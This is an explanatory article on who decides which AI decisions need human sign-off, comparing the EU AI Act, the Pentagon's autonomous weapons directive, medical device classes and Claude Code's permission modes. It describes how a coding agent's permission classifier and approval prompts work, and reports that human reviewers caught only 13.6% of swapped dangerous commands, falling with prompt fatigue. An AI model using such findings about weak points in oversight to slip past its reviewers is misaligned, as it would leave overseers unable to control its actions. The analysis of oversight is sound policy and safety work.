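# Who decides which AI decisions are high stakes enough for human sign-off

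## What it means to require human sign-off

Human sign-off means that a person must approve an AI decision or action before it takes effect. Laws, military policies and software settings require it for some uses of AI and not for others. Human oversight is a broader term for any arrangement that lets people monitor, correct or stop an AI system, whether or not anyone approves its decisions one by one. A boundary is the rule that determines which cases need human review.

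A coding agent and a military drone show how much sign-off arrangements differ. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an AI coding agent that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. In its Manual mode, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, so a command that deletes a file waits until the user approves it. The Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone, has no such step in autonomous mode. It can circle a region for up to nine hours, searching for emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, and when it detects a match it flies to the source and attacks, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09,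 a US weapon of this kind would need approval from three top officials before formal development and again before it entered service. After that, nobody would have to approve each attack.

### Where the person stands

People use "human review" for at least four different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Reviewers who approve a system before use look at its design, test results and planned use, and they judge decisions that nobody has yet made. This review can be demanding. Before a US autonomous weapon enters development, the Pentagon's reviewers cannot examine any particular target, but they have to verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, that its design accounts for risks to non-targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

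In the strict sense, human sign-off means that a person sees each actual case and nothing happens until that person agrees. Under supervision with power to stop, the machine goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. The difference is clearest when the person does nothing. In some modes, Claude Code shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown when the agent tries to delete something as important as the user's home directory, and it blocks the command if the user does not respond. With what the Pentagon calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, an operator who does not respond has in effect let the weapon fire. Under the department's definition, operators need only be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which may leave very little time in a fast engagement.

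The last option is for a person to review the AI's actions afterwards. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits files freely and the user reviews the changes later, which is reasonable when the user can undo them. Nobody can undo a missile strike, but later review can still establish responsibility and prevent a repeat. To those ends, a draft defence bill approved by a US Senate committee in June 2026 would make the military keep records of how autonomous weapons select targets and set up a repository of failures and near misses (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

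Writers on autonomous weapons say a human is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act without that person's decision, "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if neither holds. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches the first two terms to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons.

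The terms describe how people run a machine as much as how engineers built it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. The terms also don't cover approval of a system before use. A weapon with every human out of the loop may have gone through years of review first, much more than some weapons with a human in the loop.

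### The parts of a boundary

Any boundary has four parts, and two boundaries that look alike can differ in every one of them.

The unit being classified may be a product, a use of that product, or a single action. With a larger unit, people make fewer decisions but know less about each case when they make them. The unit can vary in size even within one program. A Claude Code user may approve one command, or approve a written plan and let the agent carry out all of it.

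The trigger is the feature that puts a unit inside the boundary. Four kinds matter for this comparison:

- *A list of uses.* The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, names areas of use in an annex, and a system built for a listed use counts as high-risk. A second route covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment.
- *The function of the machine.* The Pentagon looks at whether a weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. How well it steers or navigates by itself is irrelevant.
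- *A risk class.* Regulators of medical devices sort products into levels according to the harm they could do in their intended purpose, meaning the use that the maker states for them.
- *A judgement on each action.* A coding agent's permission system checks each command or edit as it comes up, against written rules or by asking another AI model.

The classifying authority is the person, body or program that decides whether a case needs human sign-off, and it may not be the one that gives the approval. At the Pentagon, three senior officials approve or reject autonomous weapons, but the military service or agency developing a weapon has to submit it to them, so it makes the first judgement about whether they need to review it. With coding agents, companies and individual developers can share this authority. Anthropic lets a company give all its developers the same permission rules, which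 each developer can then customise.

Once a case is classed as high stakes, the requirement that follows may be a test, a document, a stop button, a signature or a prompt on a screen.

### Rules and standards

A boundary can be a rule, with its content fixed in advance, such as "do not drive above 90 kilometres per hour", or a standard, which somebody applies case by case, such as "do not drive at an unreasonable speed". In *Rules Versus Standards*, the classic account of this choice, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) treated it as a matter of timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a judge or official gives a standard its content afterwards.

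The timing determines who pays. A rule is expensive to write, because its authors have to work out the right answer for every kind of case, including kinds that may never arise. A standard is cheap to write and expensive to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to predict what an official will decide, and the official has to work out each case from the beginning. So frequency matters most. Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* to apply to one case, while a standard costs *S* to write and *s* to apply. Over *n* cases the rule is cheaper when

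*n* × (*s* − *r*) > *R* − *S*.

If writing the rule takes 100 hours more and saves six minutes a case, it recovers the extra time after a thousand cases. Developers at one large company could send a thousand agent commands through a permission system in a morning. By contrast, according to CSIS, no part of the Pentagon had tried to take a weapon through senior review as of 2022, nearly ten years after the policy began. Kaplow added that people can follow a rule more closely than a standard if they can easily find out what the rule requires before they act.

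Rules catch some cases they should not and miss some that they should catch. Claude Code's special check on dangerous deletions, for example, covers two commands, `rm` and `rmdir`, but Anthropic warns that other approved commands can delete the same directories without triggering it. The check can also interrupt a command that contains no `rm` if the program cannot rule out a hidden deletion.

The regimes mix rules and standards, often using a rule to define which systems are covered and a standard to define the oversight they need. The EU's list of high-risk uses is mostly a rule, but the oversight required for those uses must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which is a standard. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon fairly tightly, then requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use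 of force", a phrase that has never had a clear definition. Just Security recounts that US diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level changes with the setting. The Senate committee's draft would make this standard somewhat more like a rule by listing what systems must have, such as a means of termination and a fail-safe for manual control.

Coding agents complicate Kaplow's calculation. In Claude Code's auto mode, a permission classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions, replaces the prompt asking a person for approval. The classifier checks actions against a long list of things to block, but it also has to apply a standard by judging whether an action goes beyond what the user asked for. Because a machine makes that judgment, *s* falls to a fraction of what it would be with a person reviewing each action. That removes much of the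 case for fixed rules, provided that the classifier judges well.

### "High risk" and "needs sign-off" are different labels

A person does not usually have to approve what a system does just because it counts as high-risk. The rest of the comparison depends on keeping the labels "high-risk" and "requires human sign-off" separate.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out when a system is high-risk under the AI Act. The human oversight requirements are in a separate provision, *Article 14*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system.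 Because these are all abilities, an organisation could run a high-risk system for a year without ever overriding it and still satisfy this part of the law.

The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which is true human sign-off. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for police, migration, border and asylum uses where it would be disproportionate. None of these rules is binding yet. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

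Military officers have made the same mistake about their own policy. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS replied that neither the directive nor any other department policy contained such a requirement. The 2023 version of the directive did not add one. Under the directive, a weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, so it is exempt from senior review. When a weapon does need that review, senior officials approve the weapon itself rather than each target. The directive may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

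An action can also require human sign-off without being high-risk. In Manual mode, a coding agent will normally wait for a person to approve even a one-line change to a web page.

| Regime | Unit | Trigger | Classifying authority | Consequence of falling inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An AI system in its intended purpose | A listed use, or a role in a regulated product that needs outside assessment | The provider at first; market surveillance authorities can check | Strict duties, including a design that people can oversee and stop; sign-off only for remote biometric identification |
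| Pentagon directive | A weapon system in its intended manner of use | Selecting and engaging targets without further operator input, with some exemptions | The service or agency developing the weapon, with advice from a working group on request | Approval by three senior officials before development and again before fielding |
| Medical device classes | A device, including software, in its intended purpose | The level of risk | The regulator, working from the use the maker states | Checks before sale that get stricter with the class |
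| Coding agents | A single action, such as one command | A match with a permission rule, or a judgement on the action | The user, the employer or the vendor through settings; in auto mode, a classifier | The action waits for a person's approval, or the program refuses it |

Only the arrangement in the last row routinely holds up single actions for a person's approval, and even there a classifier is replacing the person. Claude Code now normally starts in auto mode when a developer opens it in a terminal, so unless the user or the employer chooses otherwise, the classifier reviews most of the actions that once produced an approval prompt.

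## What makes a decision high stakes, and when review is worth its cost

Nobody needs to sign off before a coding agent overwrites a scratch file. Before the same agent publishes its employer's entire source code, somebody probably should. The stakes differ, but "stakes" covers several properties of a decision, and a boundary drawn around one of them can miss the others. Five matter here:

- *Severity*: how badly the harm hurts each person or organisation that suffers it.
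- *Probability*: how likely a given decision is to cause that harm.
- *Irreversibility*: how much of the harm remains once people have noticed it and done what they can to repair it.
- *Number affected*: a clerk's slip may reach one person, while a fault in software that treats everyone's case the same way may reach all of them.
- *Effect on rights*: whether the decision touches something a person is entitled to, such as liberty, equal treatment or a hearing, even when little money depends on it.

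The decision with the higher average loss can be the easier one to reverse. A phone company's billing software might overcharge a million customers by €4 each and refund them all a month later, while a drug pump might give a fatal dose once in ten million uses. If a death counts as a loss of €5 million, the average loss is €0.50 per dose for the pump and €4 per bill for the billing error. Anyone ranking them by average loss would have a person review the billing first, even though only the death is irreversible.

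Sometimes the stakes are high whichever way the decision goes. US child protection agencies receive about four million calls a year alleging maltreatment (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*), and social workers have minutes to decide which families to investigate. A child may suffer further abuse or die if they pass over the wrong family, but every mistaken investigation intrudes on people who have done nothing. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, workers without an algorithm investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the study adjusted for differences in risk.

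Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 10 to rate the harm a coding agent does. A fully reversible action confined to the user's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a live company database scores 7, and irreversible harm to the whole company scores 10. The scale combines severity, irreversibility and reach into one number, which is workable for software, where the three often rise together. It doesn't account for people's rights, so a court or a benefits office would have to add them before using it.

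### What a review costs and what it buys

Suppose that a decision has a probability *p* of being harmful, and that the harm is a loss of *H*. Without review, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. A reviewer stops a share *d* of the harmful decisions, which is the catch rate, and each review costs *c*. With review, the expected total is therefore (1 − *d*) × *p* × *H* + *c*. Review pays when this comes to less than *p* × *H*, which simplifies to

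*d* × *p* × *H* > *c*.

Whether review is worth its cost depends heavily on *d*, as some invented figures show. Suppose one action in a thousand does €10,000 of damage, so the expected loss is €10 per action, and a review takes two minutes and costs €2. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions saves €5 per action, which is more than the review costs. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of them saves only €1.36, so the company would lose less money without the review.

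*H* takes into account severity and the number of people affected. It also takes into account irreversibility, because it should include only the loss that later correction would not repair. *H* is a poor measure of rights violations. If a bank refuses a woman a loan because of her nationality and she gets the same loan elsewhere the next day, she has lost an afternoon, but most people would say the bank has done her a serious wrong.

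The cost *c* includes the reviewer's time, the delay to good decisions, and the good decisions that reviewers overturn. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did so, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A rule that gives every judge the final decision therefore allows the bad overrides along with the good ones.

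### What 1,053 testers missed

In August 2026, shortly before making auto mode the default for most subscribers, Anthropic published a measurement of *d* for coding agents. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which ran in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

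The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's permission classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also counted the disagreements. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved and allowed 6 that a person rejected. The remaining counts can be found by subtraction.

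| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a person and the classifier had both checked every command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. People caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier let through.

The 13.6% rate may not apply to all developers. The testers were working outside their own code and had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer who could lose a week's work may read more carefully. Each tester saw one swapped prompt, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized how late the swap came, and people who click quickly, and so get through more prompts, could account for part of the fall. The experiment has no figure for harmless commands that the classifier blocked, even though a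 classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial interest in showing that auto mode was safe to leave running.

Even if developers working in their own code were three times as alert as the testers, they would still miss almost six dangerous commands in ten. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted the main point in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real", but pointed out that the classifier still lets through 11%.

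Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm (level 7 or above on the company's scale) that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users choose their own mode, so differences in users and projects could explain some of the gap. An AI model also did the grading.

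Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the written plans they are asked to approve. The high approval rate alone proves little, because most prompts concern safe commands. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous either, and the user must often have wanted something else. But the contrast suggests that people read what the agent shows them when it appears rarely and they have an opinion about it.

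### Why the catch rate falls as reviews pile up

Rarity may have contributed more than tiredness to the fall from 17% to 5%. Psychologists who study visual search have known for two decades that people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

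*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies of how people search for rare targets. When targets became rare, searchers wanted more evidence before reporting one, although they could still tell a target from a harmless item about as well as before. According to a leading account, they also gave up looking sooner. Radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices, so training does not remove it.

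It is less certain that this effect carries over to permission prompts, because reading a command is not much like looking for a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. In several of the experiments, the effect also disappeared when participants weren't told whether their answers were right. A developer who approves prompts all day does get crude feedback, since nothing goes wrong, and that plausibly has the same effect as being told.

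Hospitals and clinics offer a closer comparison, because their software interrupts clinicians with reminders and warnings all day. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than 1.2 million reminders received by 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to act on any given one. They were also 10% less likely to act for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians who saw more patients did not respond less, and responses to six new reminders did not decline over the following months. The study is observational, and ignoring a reminder is sometimes the right call, but the results suggest that the number of uninformative interruptions contributes more to alert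 fatigue than workload or familiarity with a reminder.

A wider boundary therefore does damage in two ways. The cases it adds are usually safer than those already inside, which lowers the average *p*, and their presence lowers *d* for everything else on the reviewer's list. Suppose that the list already contains *K* harmful cases and that one more review reduces the catch rate by a small amount *δ*. Adding a case is then worthwhile only if, roughly,

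*d* × *p* × *H* > *c* + *δ* × *K* × *H*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review list contains 20 harmful cases, the reviewer catches 10% of them, and each added review lowers that catch rate by 0.01 percentage points. Even if reviews took no time or money, a new case would need more than a 2% chance of harm to be worth adding. Adding a prompt "just to be safe" often makes the reviewer less likely to stop the actions that are dangerous.

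### Fifty reviews against a thousand

This example combines the testers' catch rates with invented assumptions. An agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous. A reviewer spends 15 seconds on each review, and catches 17% of the dangerous actions among the first 50 reviews and 5% after that. In one arrangement, the reviewer checks every action, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly. In the other, the reviewer checks only 50 actions chosen by a filter, which include 18 of the 20 dangerous ones.

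| | Review all 1,000 | Review the filtered 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions the reviewer sees | 20 | 18 |
| Dangerous actions caught, on average | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Share of all dangerous actions caught | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Reviewer's time | 4 hours 10 minutes | 12.5 minutes |

Reviewing only the 50 filtered actions catches almost three times as many dangerous ones as reading all 1,000. Even a filter that put only a third of the dangerous actions into the 50 would let the reviewer catch as many as reading everything would. The example may understate the advantage of filtering, because more than a third of the filtered actions are dangerous, and people find common targets more easily than rare ones.

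But 15% is still a bad result. A filter that flags 50 actions, including 18 of the 20 dangerous ones, could block all 50. That would stop 90% of the dangerous actions, along with 32 harmless ones. Asking a person to approve the flagged actions makes sense only if the 32 harmless ones are worth saving, or if the person has information about them that the filter lacks. Anthropic has in effect chosen blocking for most flagged actions, and the agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user if it can't find one. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

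### Reviewers who trust the machine

The testers were judging an agent's commands. In medicine and government, reviewers more often see a recommendation, which adds the problem of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it.

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* reports these figures but warns against applying them directly to hospitals, since the study didn't use a real AI product.

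Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) give a more realistic picture in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

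When physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. This depended largely on how they judged the citations. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no cited source supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on the hope that showing reviewers the AI's evidence will make review reliable.

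Some studies report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they count all assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, and they dropped a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion in 38 of all 560 assessments, about 7%. By the same count, Chanda's physicians made harmful reversals in 3% of their 736 decisions, although they gave way about a third of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. Only the rate among cases where the AI is wrong is useful for deciding where to require human sign-off.

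That rate may also be lowest for the recommendations that most need correction. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

Reviewers do no better at protecting rights. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some had advice from an AI that used gender and nationality, some had advice from an AI that ignored both, and some had no AI. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned the first group that relying on it might lead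 them to discriminate, but participants followed both AIs equally often.

The best case for human judgement comes from Grimon and Mills, who ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 reports of child maltreatment. For a randomly chosen set of families, the teams deciding whom to investigate could consult an algorithm that scored each child's risk of removal to foster care from 1 to 20. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21% among children in that group, although the teams investigated no more families than before. For legal and practical reasons, Grimon and Mills could not test the algorithm deciding alone, but their estimates suggest that workers with the algorithm did better than it would have done without them.

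These workers had advantages that a developer facing a permission prompt lacks. They knew what the caller had just alleged, which the score did not include, and they discussed each family in teams of about five. They also had to make the decision themselves, because the algorithm did not give them one they could simply approve.

### What oversight rules ask of people

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks most oversight policies rest on the untested assumption that people can reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably. Second, because the policies assume that they can, governments feel free to adopt faulty or contested algorithms, and front-line staff take the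 blame when one does harm. Green has also said that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to get through (quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

The EU AI Act's provision on over-reliance seems to anticipate part of this, but being aware of the danger may not help much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ordinary ChatGPT recommendations on six cases, and their diagnostic scores averaged 84.9%. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and averaged 73.3%, though they were free to ignore the advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the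 training may have done some good, but it did not prevent the errors from lowering scores.

Green would move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for one and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it plans. The public would then have a say. For the cost condition, this means that whoever relies on *d* would have to measure it first.

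Green objects to letting a machine decide and trusting a person to catch its errors. The child protection trial doesn't contradict him, because the government workers there made the decisions themselves, using an algorithm. Children were better off, which shows that people and algorithms can work well together. The trial also provides the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce.

### When the machine errs less

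If a machine makes fewer mistakes alone than with a person checking it, preventing mistakes is not a reason to keep the person. This may be true in medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well by itself. It also describes a 2026 trial in which doctors working with AI improved but did not reliably beat the AI alone.

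Many people would still want a human to decide whether someone goes to prison or loses custody of a child. They argue that such a decision should treat the person as an individual, that someone must answer for it, that the person must be able to make their case to somebody who can change the outcome, and that these things are worth some additional errors. They also have to assume that only a human decision-maker can provide these things, and most objections are to that assumption.

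The appeal to dignity is that a statistical model scores people by their resemblance to earlier cases, so a claimant's outcome depends partly on what strangers of the same age and income once did. A person can consider what makes this claimant different. The child protection teams seem to have done so when they considered recent changes in a family that the risk score did not reflect. But people also sort others into categories. Before making any choices, 60% of the professionals in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues said that they preferred German applicants. An official with three minutes per file may give a claimant no more individual attention than the claimant would get from software, and being wrongly refused is also an indignity. Dignity is therefore a reason to want a decision-maker who pays attention to the claimant, but a signature is poor evidence that the official did so.

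Accountability seems a stronger reason for human sign-off, because nobody can discipline, sue or vote out software, but naming a person on a decision does not guarantee that they are responsible for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two tests. Under "tracking", the system's behaviour must respond to people's reasons. Under "tracing", its behaviour must lead back to a person who understood it and could influence it. A named manager who can neither understand nor change the system fails the tracing test. The EU's data protection supervisor likewise warned that adding a human should not be a way to deflect accountability (EDPS, 2025). Organisations can also be held liable for a system as a whole and required to pay compensation, without anyone approving each case. Accountability does require someone with the power to change how the system behaves, but that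 person may never see an individual case.

A right to be heard comes closest to requiring a person in each case. Someone facing a refusal may know that the records are wrong, or that an unusual circumstance explains them, and needs to tell somebody who can understand this and act on it. EU data protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The usual objection, that the hearing can come afterwards, is right for a parking fine. The machine can take the first decision, and human officials need only hear from people who appeal. Appeals work badly when people do not know that a decision has been made about them, as with families whom an agency considers and never contacts. They fail when the harm is done before the appeal, because a family that has lost its home cannot get much from a hearing six months later. The right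 to be heard is therefore an argument for sign-off before a decision takes effect when the harm would be irreversible.

Requiring human decisions can also lead to more errors. Suppose a hypothetical benefits agency decides 10,000 claims a year, and its software gets 4% of them wrong while officials get 6% wrong. Having officials decide would mean 200 more wrong decisions a year, and some of the people affected would lose money they were entitled to. Those people have rights too, which matters when defenders of human decisions argue that rights should not be traded against error rates.

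The agency could avoid part of the dilemma by requiring an official to approve every refusal but letting the software grant claims by itself, since few people demand a hearing when their claim is granted. If the software proposed to refuse 2,000 of the 10,000 claims, officials would have five times as long for each one as they would if they reviewed them all. They would need that time, because an official who merely confirms the software's proposal has not given the claimant a hearing.

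## Boundaries drawn by use: the EU AI Act's high-risk list

Under the EU AI Act, the maker of an AI system classifies it once, before selling it, by what it is for. Software built to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits is normally a high-risk system, whether it grants a claim or refuses it. By contrast, a benefits agency that lets software grant claims but has officials approve refusals draws its boundary by the outcome of each decision.

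Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be high-risk through product law or through a list of uses. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission notes that some automated decision-making falls outside this definition, so the Act may not cover a simple hand-written rule that refuses every late claim.

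### AI inside regulated products

The product route has two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body before sale. Annex I includes the laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component.

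Suppose a lift has two AI systems. One stops the doors from closing on people. The other learns when residents leave for work and sends the lift to their floor in advance. The door system is a safety component because it prevents injuries. The scheduling system only saves time, so it isn't one unless its failure could hurt somebody.

The European Parliament and Council sharpened this distinction in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They thought the old definition of a safety component was so unclear that it might make too many systems high-risk. Under the new one, a component qualifies if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes does not qualify unless its failure would create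 such a danger. The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main rules. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

An AI system classified as high-risk by this route does not always need an outside assessor. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed official technical standards, and the manufacturer keeps that option if it also follows the standards for high-risk AI.

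### The eight areas of Annex III

Annex III names eight areas and lists particular uses within each. An AI system intended for a listed use is high-risk unless an exception applies, while a system for another purpose in the same area is not. Most of the examples below come from the European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026. The infrastructure example follows a summary of the draft by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

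| Area | High-risk use | Nearby use that is not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Searching camera footage for a fugitive by comparing people's gait with a stored profile | Following a person by their red scarf |
| Critical infrastructure | Directly protecting the physical integrity of a gas or water supply | Optimising the supply, or protecting it only from cyberattacks |
| Education and training | Deciding who gets into a university | Sorting applications by the level of course applied for |
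| Employment | Ranking job applicants | Scheduling their interviews |
| Essential services and benefits | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Scoring a company's creditworthiness from its accounts |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence for the police | Detecting money laundering for an accounting firm that has its own legal duty to look for it |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Helping officials to examine asylum applications | Scanning visa files and marking exact duplicates |
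| Justice and democracy | Influencing the outcome of an election | Organising a campaign's logistics |

Some of the uses in the last column, such as following a scarf or scoring a company, are not on the list. Others, such as scheduling interviews and marking duplicates, are part of a listed use but qualify for an exception. The maker has paperwork to do only if it relies on the exception.

A high-risk label doesn't make a use legal. The Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, for example, and treats it as high-risk elsewhere.

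### The exception in Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) exempts a system from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Under the Commission's draft, makers only have to show that the system meets one of four conditions, without estimating the risk. A system that meets none of them is high-risk even if it is harmless.

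- *It performs a narrow procedural task.* Software may turn scanned visa documents into searchable text and file them under fixed headings. It goes beyond a procedural task if it labels some of them "useful" and others "less useful".
- *It improves the result of work that a person has completed.* Software may make an official's written decision clearer, but it may not produce a materially different result.
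- *It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.* Software may point out that a teacher's marks have become inconsistent, provided that a person properly reviews the matter before anyone changes a mark.
- *It prepares for an assessment.* Software may show a benefits official which legal provisions are relevant. It loses the exception if it recommends what to do about a particular claim.

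The Commission reads all four narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

None of them is available to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Merely grouping people by age or height does not necessarily count. In the Commission's example, software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions might qualify as detecting patterns, but it is high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. In practice, the profiling rule makes the exception unavailable for many of the gravest uses on the list, including scoring borrowers and predicting whether an offender will reoffend.

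Makers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exception, although authorities can check and fine those who misclassify a system to avoid the rules. Before selling the system, the maker must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. Under the draft, the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose, state which listed use it falls under and which condition it meets, and explain why the maker thinks it does not profile anyone. The maker must hand over the assessment if a national authority asks.

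The Omnibus kept the duty to register but no longer requires makers to briefly summarize their reasons for claiming the exemption or to list the member states where the system is available. An outsider who looks up an exempted system will therefore see which condition the maker relies on, but not why the maker thinks it applies.

### Intended purpose and human involvement

Makers state a system's intended purpose in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents, and the Commission wants these materials to be consistent. If a company markets a general AI assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose under the draft. A clause in the terms of service that forbids hiring decisions would not exclude that use if the sales page showed the assistant choosing between candidates.

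A customer can also legally become the provider. If an employer takes a general assistant whose maker excluded hiring and turns it into a tool for ranking applicants, the employer takes on the duties of the maker of a high-risk system because it has changed the assistant's intended purpose.

Adding human sign-off does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because the Commission reasons that a human reviewer does not change what the system is for. Human involvement can only help to show that the system's task is minor, for instance because a person has already completed the assessment before the software starts work. The draft gives the example of a tool that runs background checks on job applicants and labels them low, medium or high risk. Recruiters formally review the applicants, but they may exclude those labelled high risk before anyone reads their files, so the Commission counts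 the tool as high-risk.

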